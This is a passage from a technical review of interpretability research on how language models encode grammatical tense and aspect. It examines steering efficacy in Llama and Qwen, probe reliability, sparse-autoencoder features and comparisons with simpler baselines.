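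The main score was efficacy, the share of outputs that had the target property and weren't degenerate. An output counted as degenerate if it had no verb or repeated itself too much. For free sentences, efficacy was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen for tense, but 66% and 51% for aspect. In the other tasks, it ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen.

Aspect may be harder to steer than tense because it often takes several words. Changing "drives" to "drove" replaces one word, but "has been driving" requires the model to produce three words in a row, and steering adds the same vector at each step.

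The results for free sentences may be too high for two reasons. First, the researchers excluded sentences that already had the target tense from the copying and conversion tasks, but they don't mention doing so for free sentences. One of their examples of steering towards the past begins "The sun was setting over" both with and without steering. Second, they searched for the best setting and don't report using separate prompts for the final test. For free sentences in Llama, they tried 15 strengths at each layer, or 480 settings if they covered all 32 layers, and reported the highest efficacy. Choosing the best setting matters little for a result near 100%, but it makes the 18% look worse, since that was also the best result from many settings.

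### Strength and the size of activations

Llama needed values of α from 5 to 25, and Qwen needed 100 to 250. The best value also tended to rise with depth. Activations get longer from layer to layer and are longer in Qwen, so adding a vector of the same length turns them less. Adding a vector of length 5 at a right angle to an activation of length 10 turns it by about 27 degrees. The same vector turns an activation of length 100 by only about 3 degrees, and it would need a length of 50 to turn it by 27.

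Turning the activation matters more than the absolute distance it moves because these models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward layer processes it. The researchers offer a different explanation, that longer activations carry more information and so need stronger steering to overwrite it. They also found that the distance the activations extend along the direction of the original tense grew with depth too, and stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's length, which fits both explanations. Comparisons of steering across layers or models should report the strength relative to the length of the activations.

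### Just before the verb

The researchers then examined a few copying and conversion prompts by hand, varying where they added the direction. The table shows the effect of steering Llama towards the past by target addition. Without steering, Llama wrote "It is snowing" in both tasks.

| Where they added the past direction | Copying "It is snowing" | Converting "It was snowing" to the present |
|---|---|---|
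| All verb tokens in the prompt sentence | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt sentence | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Latest token at every step of writing | It was a day... | It was a year... |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |

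Steering works best just before the verb because that is where the model predicts the verb. In "It is snowing", the activation at "It" determines the scores of "is" and "was". Steering at "is" is too late because the model has already written the verb, and steering at the end of the prompt is too early because the next word is "It". Steering at every step does change "is" to "was", but it also interferes when the model should produce "snowing", so the sentence continues differently.

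Changing the verb in the prompt worked for copying but not for conversion. The researchers suggest that conversion involves more complex grammatical reasoning. The example above has a simpler explanation. The prompt sentence is already in the past, so pushing "was snowing" further towards the past doesn't change the task, which still requires an answer in the present tense.

This part of the study used only three examples per task and two target tenses, too few to establish a general rule. But the main experiments steered at every step, the setting that produced "It was a day". The low scores for copying and conversion may therefore reflect the timing of the steering as much as the directions. Better timing is harder in practice because it requires knowing in advance where the verb will come.

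### Subtracting the old tense

Source subtraction, which removes the old tense as the new one is added, lowered steering efficacy by 4% on average in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen compared with adding the new tense alone. Projection subtraction, another way to remove the old tense, mostly avoided this loss but had no clear advantage over adding the new tense alone.

The researchers give two conflicting explanations for this. In their discussion of position, they say that removing the old tense should help if the two directions are truly perpendicular, because adding the new tense alone would leave the old one untouched. In their conclusion, they say that removing the old tense doesn't help because the directions are approximately perpendicular.

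A simpler explanation may be that the activations extended only a short way along the old direction compared with the size of the pushes. On average, they extended less than about 2 in Llama, where the pushes were 5 to 25, and less than about 15 in Qwen, where the pushes were 100 to 250. Removing the small remainder of the old tense hardly matters when the new one is that much stronger. But subtracting the old direction at full strength moves the activation far past zero, to values that ordinary sentences probably never produce.

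### Changes beyond the verb

Steering often changed what a sentence was about. In the researchers' examples from Llama, one prompt normally produced "The sun is shining brightly in the sky." Steering towards the past added a wedding: "The sun was shining brightly on the day of the wedding". Steering three different prompts towards the present led to a 25-year-old in every output, twice a woman and once a man. Two outputs steered towards the future mentioned a new policy in schools.

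These repetitions suggest that the directions contain more than tense. The mean of the present-tense training sentences includes anything else they share, such as a first-person subject, and the estimate may not remove it. Another possible explanation is that the push affects only the first words. "I am" is a natural way to start a present-tense sentence, and because the researchers always took the most likely next token, the same beginning would tend to lead to the same continuation.

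The paper measures such shifts with BERTScore, which compares two texts using another model's activations and gives identical texts a score of 1. Compared with the unsteered outputs, successfully steered ones scored on average 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for copying and 0.77 for conversion. The low score for free sentences is unsurprising, but the 0.69 for copying is more worrying because an ideal output would change only the verb. However, the paper gives no score for a pair like "It is snowing" and "It was snowing" for comparison.

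They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. They call a relative change below 10 minor, and 19 of the 28 combinations of model, task, property and method were below that threshold. They don't say whether 10 means 10% or a factor of ten. The largest change, 240, came from steering aspect in Qwen's free sentences, where they report that the quality of the text collapsed. The 51% efficacy for aspect comes from the same setting. Choosing tokens partly at random, instead of always taking the most likely one, didn't reliably prevent degenerate text.

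Steering also failed to control tense and aspect independently, even though the cosine between their directions was near zero. The researchers define selectivity as the share of all outputs that were successful, weren't degenerate and kept the other property unchanged. It averaged below 50%, partly because steering sometimes failed altogether, and an efficacy of 18% limits selectivity to 18%. The share of successful outputs that kept the other property unchanged would be a fairer measure. But the researchers conclude that steering one property often influences both, and suspect that it changes more of the activation than they intended.

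Steering sometimes produced exactly the intended output. Qwen normally converted "He has been earning a six figure salary" to "He has earned a six figure salary". When steered towards the progressive, it instead produced "He is earning a six figure salary", which keeps the same tense and topic.

### Probes as judges

The model processed each finished text again without steering, and a probe classified it, as in the translation experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues. The probes were trained on sentences with a single verb, but the models often wrote sentences with several, sometimes in different tenses. The probes' nearly perfect scores on the BIG-bench sentences don't show how accurate they are on sentences with several verbs.

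One of the examples is doubtful. When steered towards the future, Llama wrote "I'm going to the store to buy some milk." The researchers present this as a case where steering produced the target tense, as identified by the probe. But in their own grid "am going" is a present progressive, like "is driving", and "going to" here introduces a place, not a future action. The probe may have responded to the words "going to", which often mark the future in English.

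The probe can also label the tense correctly in a sentence that fails in other ways. In the copying task, the researchers steered "He has thought about this" towards the past and got "He had not thought about anything else." This output would count as both successful and selective because the tense changed from present to past and the aspect stayed perfect, but the steering also added a negation and changed the meaning. The researchers acknowledge that their four main scores don't capture such changes and suggest using a language model as a judge for final evaluations. For tense, a parser or a few human readers could check the verbs directly, which would be quick with only 83 free sentences per setting.

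## Does the feature track tense or the words that signal it?

A "past-tense feature" may respond to words that usually signal the past rather than to tense itself, just as a probe for the future may respond to the words "going to". It would still appear to track tense on ordinary text, because "was", "-ed" and "yesterday" often occur together there.

Such a feature could be a detector for the word "was", which was all that the prompts for Pythia-70m required. It could also detect the ending "-ed", which past tenses share with participles ("has walked") and adjectives. *Yseop at SemEval-2020 Task 5* (2020), an entry in a competition to identify counterfactuals, describes a rule-based grammar that mistook the adjective "prepared" in "He wasn't prepared" for a past-tense verb or a participle. Or the feature could detect time adverbs such as "yesterday". If it is none of these, it could still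 track either the grammatical marking of past tense in any verb form or the meaning of past time, whatever words convey it.

To test for past time, researchers need a definition that doesn't depend on verb forms. *An Annotation Scheme for Reichenbach's Verbal Tense Structure* (2012) builds on one such definition, which uses Reichenbach's speech, event and reference times. Researchers also have to decide beforehand whether "past time" means that the event comes before the time of speech, as in "I have slept", or that the reference time does.

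### Separating form from time

The table shows how five imaginary detectors, each responding to only one thing, would behave on four short sentences. It is an illustration, since none of the tense experiments above included such a set of sentences.

| Sentence | "was" | "-ed" | "yesterday" | Past-tense marking | Past time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday she walked | off | on | on | on | on |
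| If she walked tomorrow | off | on | off | on | off |
| So yesterday he walks in | off | off | on | off | on |
| She will walk tomorrow | off | off | off | off | off |

The second sentence has a fake past (past-tense marking without past time), and the third is in the historical present (the present tense used to tell a story about the past). Together they separate tense marking from time. But the "-ed" column is still identical to the one for past-tense marking, and the "yesterday" column to the one for past time. Three more sentences make the columns in each pair differ.

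| Sentence | "was" | "-ed" | "yesterday" | Past-tense marking | Past time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She went home | off | off | off | on | on |
| She will have walked home by noon tomorrow | off | on | off | off | off |
| It's 1995, we're at my wedding, and he walks in | off | off | off | off | on |

The year in the last sentence is still a clue to past time. No text can convey past time without some clue, so a test of whether the feature tracks meaning has to use many different clues and check that the feature responds to all of them.

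Because these models read from left to right, researchers should also put the adverb first ("If tomorrow she walked") and record the feature's highest strength anywhere in the sentence.

### What each experiment rules out

Li and Subramani's probes recognised nearly all past forms in ordinary English. Detecting "was" or "-ed" alone is unlikely to explain this, because so many common verbs are irregular, but a probe could still get this result by combining detectors for many individual words. Li and Wisniewski used Chinese sentences, so their probe could not have relied on verb endings, because Chinese verbs have none for tense. However, it was only slightly more accurate than always answering "present".

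Merullo and colleagues' vector made irregular past forms more likely in a prompt without "was" or an adverb, so it doesn't need either and doesn't just promote the spelling "-ed". It might still promote participles, and comparing "went" with "gone" would show whether it does. Todd and colleagues took their vector from lists of verb pairs without sentences around them, so it must reflect a relation between word forms rather than adverbs or past time.

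In Pythia-70m, prompts such as "While the teacher was talking, the student" rule out "-ed" and adverbs as the source of the difference, but not "was". The Qwen prompts, such as "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", rule out "was" but not adverbs or "-ed", because the adverb is the clue to the tense and all the verbs are regular, so their past forms end in "-ed". The features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in several languages can't be detectors for the English "-ed", though they could detect words meaning "was" or "when".

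*TenseLoC* tests its probes on sentences without adverbs, so the probes can't be relying on them, but its multiple-choice prompts do include adverbs. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* uses twelve verb forms and counts "had driven" as past but "has driven" as present, so the feature can't simply be detecting participles. This is also evidence against the feature tracking whether an event happened earlier, because "has driven" describes an earlier event too. The feature could still be detecting a list of words such as "was", "had" and "drove", or tracking an earlier reference time. To rule out reference time, researchers would have to score fake pasts or historical presents separately, which none of these experiments does.

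### The nearest tests

Research on misleading sentences comes closest to testing participles. In "The woman brought the letter fainted", "brought" first looks like the main verb, but it is a participle, and the sentence means that the woman who was brought the letter fainted. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) compared such sentences with versions that use "given" instead, which can only be a participle, and with versions that add "who was". It measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, at the main verb ("fainted" in this example).

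The larger models had less trouble after "given" than after "brought", so they made some use of the verb's form. But even after "given", leaving out "who was" made the main verb more surprising, and this effect was clear in every model except one (p = 0.08). The models were mostly recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and the study examined only their predictions.

*Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) used 20 sentences of this type to compare surprisal with the distance between GPT-2's internal vectors for the misleading and clarified versions of each sentence. This distance shows that the vectors differ, but not whether the difference concerns tense.

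*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) identified individual sparse features in Pythia-70m, using an adapted set of 72 misleading sentences, some of which contain "brought". In another type of sentence in the set, a noun looks like the object of one verb but is the subject of the next, as in "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset". The circuit for this type has mostly word detectors in the early layers and many syntactic features in the late ones. "Phoned" is a past tense on either reading, so the circuit can't show how the model separates past tenses from participles. The same method could show this with "she walked" and "she has walked".

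For conditionals, the evidence again comes from a model's output. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tested GPT-3 on passages where changing the tense changed the sensible ending, for example from "fish" to "cabbages". GPT-3's preference shifted toward the sensible ending, and tense had a stronger effect than the other two markers tested, a sentence boundary and the phrase "in fact". GPT-3 therefore responded to tense as a sign of whether a situation was real or imagined, but the result doesn't show whether it used the same internal feature as for ordinary past tenses.

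*Genre determining prediction* (2021) describes a more extreme case than the historical present. German speakers discussing football use the plain present for things that could have happened in a past match but didn't. An English pundit does the same by saying "If he scores there, they win" the day after a defeat. Transcripts of such talk would provide natural sentences that use a present-tense verb for a past event that never happened.

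### How researchers have tested grammatical number

Grammatical number is a better-developed example. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m and looked for the features that make it choose "is" or "are". They used four kinds of sentences, including "The man in the park", where the next verb agrees with the first noun, and "The man that the dog", where it agrees with the second. A feature that only detects a plural noun somewhere in the prompt would fail when the two nouns differ in number.

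They scored the model's preference on 367 pairs of verb forms. For each pair, they took the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's, and they gave less weight to verbs that the model was unlikely to produce. To find candidate features, they used Cliff's delta, which measures how well two sets of strengths separate:

Cliff's delta = share of pairs where the plural is stronger − share where the singular is stronger

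Suppose a feature has strengths of 3, 4 and 5 on three plural nouns and 0, 1 and 4 on three singular ones. Of the nine plural-singular pairs, the feature is stronger on the plural noun in seven and on the singular noun in one, and one pair is a tie. The delta is (7 − 1)/9, or 0.67, just short of the 0.7 that Solinsky and Pakhomov required in either direction.

They then swapped each feature's strength between matching singular and plural sentences and calculated how much of the difference in preference the swap accounted for:

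effect = (score after the swap − original score) / (score of the other sentence − original score)

If the singular sentence scores 2, the plural one scores −1, and the swap raises the plural sentence's score to 0.5, the effect is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The next table gives the effects for the strongest feature in each model's word vectors, on prompts such as "The men that the dog sees".

| Model | Plural sentence given the singular value | Singular sentence given the plural value |
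|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

All three features are stronger on plural nouns. Across the three shorter sentence types, the three models' word vectors contained only one important feature that was stronger on singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. The larger effect of removing plurality fits this conclusion in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama.

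A tense study could use the same swaps to test whether models mark the past and treat the present as a default. The experiment on Pythia-70m moved values only from the "is" prompt to the "was" prompt.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also describe four mistakes caused by their early methods. Measuring only one verb pair, such as "is" and "are", mixes number with the progressive, because both words are also auxiliaries. The pair "is" and "was" has the same problem. A single sentence pair can turn up a feature for something narrower, such as plural nouns for people. Gradients missed two features that had strong effects when the researchers swapped the features' full values.

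The fourth mistake matters most for steering. When the researchers set one feature to a high value at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog sees", plural verbs consistently became more likely. When they left it alone, its strength depended on the noun inside the relative clause, not the main subject, so the model wasn't using the feature for the agreement it seemed to control. Tense directions that work only at strengths far beyond those in ordinary text need the same check.

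Another of their experiments passes this test. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but a plural feature from "boys" is still weakly active at the end of the prompt. When the researchers removed this feature there, the model's preference for singular verbs increased, so the feature affects the output at its natural strength.

For Gemma and Llama, the study of grammatical number examined only features of the word vectors, which are the same in every context. Those results can't show whether a feature represents plural meaning or just a list of plural words. A noun like "deer" would be a better test because its number, like the tense of "put", is clear only from context. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that "One deer" might need a different feature, but only as a hypothesis.

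### Single units and tense

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared number with many other parts of grammar. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 English phenomena, using 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for each. A unit is one entry of the residual stream at one layer. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably between correct and incorrect sentences.

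They made this selection separately on two halves of the sentences. The two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% when they assigned the labels "correct" and "incorrect" at random. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random units lowered it by 1.7. The average drop for the selected units varied by model, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. The work on Qwen's past-tense heads and Pythia-70m's tense features reports no such checks.

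Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. To check whether these units respond to grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. This is close to the lowest overlap between types of agreement, 15%, so part of the shared response may come from unusual wording.

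Unlike the English phenomena, the Russian ones include a category for tense. In Gemma, pairs of tense phenomena shared 24.9% of their units, compared with 12.8% for pairs of a tense phenomenon and one from another category. This suggests that some units are specific to tense. But the test compares correct sentences with incorrect ones, not past with present, so these units may respond to mistakes in any tense.

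### Sparse features against simpler methods

Even a feature that passes the separating test may not be the best available measure of tense. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder features with simpler methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's machine-written labels for the features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained it, and the simpler methods learned from 144 labelled examples.

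Difference in means, the simplest activation-based method, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. The table gives each method's average scores for detecting a concept and for steering the model to write about it. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

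| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |

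A language model gives three ratings, for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the steering score is their harmonic mean. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

A classifier that only counts words detected concepts about as well as the best sparse feature for each one. Those concepts were mostly topics rather than grammar, and Wu and colleagues note that word counts exploit habits in machine-written text. Still, a study of tense needs this comparison even more, because a feature that seems to track tense may be responding only to the words that signal it. If counting "was", "yesterday" and common past forms detects past-tense sentences as well as the feature does, the feature's accuracy isn't evidence that it represents anything more abstract.

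Good detection didn't guarantee good steering here either. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

Wu and colleagues blame the poor result partly on the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by matching features of Gemma-2-9b-it to the topic tags that users give posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For several forums, the selected features steered the model about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline, but prompting still did better.

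The reply strengthens the case for sparse features, but less than the comparison with LoRA suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, so topics without a good feature dropped out, whereas *AxBench* fixed its concepts first. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that they chose a steering strength for each feature, while *AxBench* used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this difference probably doesn't explain the improvement.

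Tense is a concept fixed in advance, like those in *AxBench*. Even if some of an autoencoder's features have accurate labels, it may have no feature for the past tense, or several. Solinsky and Pakhomov found several features for the plural that behaved almost identically, and suspect that the autoencoder had split one property among them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that an autoencoder's features aren't guaranteed to be a complete list, and cite research in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

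Calling one of these units "the past-tense feature" therefore overstates the evidence. A researcher who wants to use the name should at least compare the unit with word counts and with a difference in means between past and present sentences. The prompts proposed for Pythia-70m would suit the comparison with word counts because they all contain both "is" and "was". Word counts can't distinguish "The teacher who was ill is talking" from "The teacher who is ill was talking". If the feature can't either, "active after 'was'" is a more accurate label.
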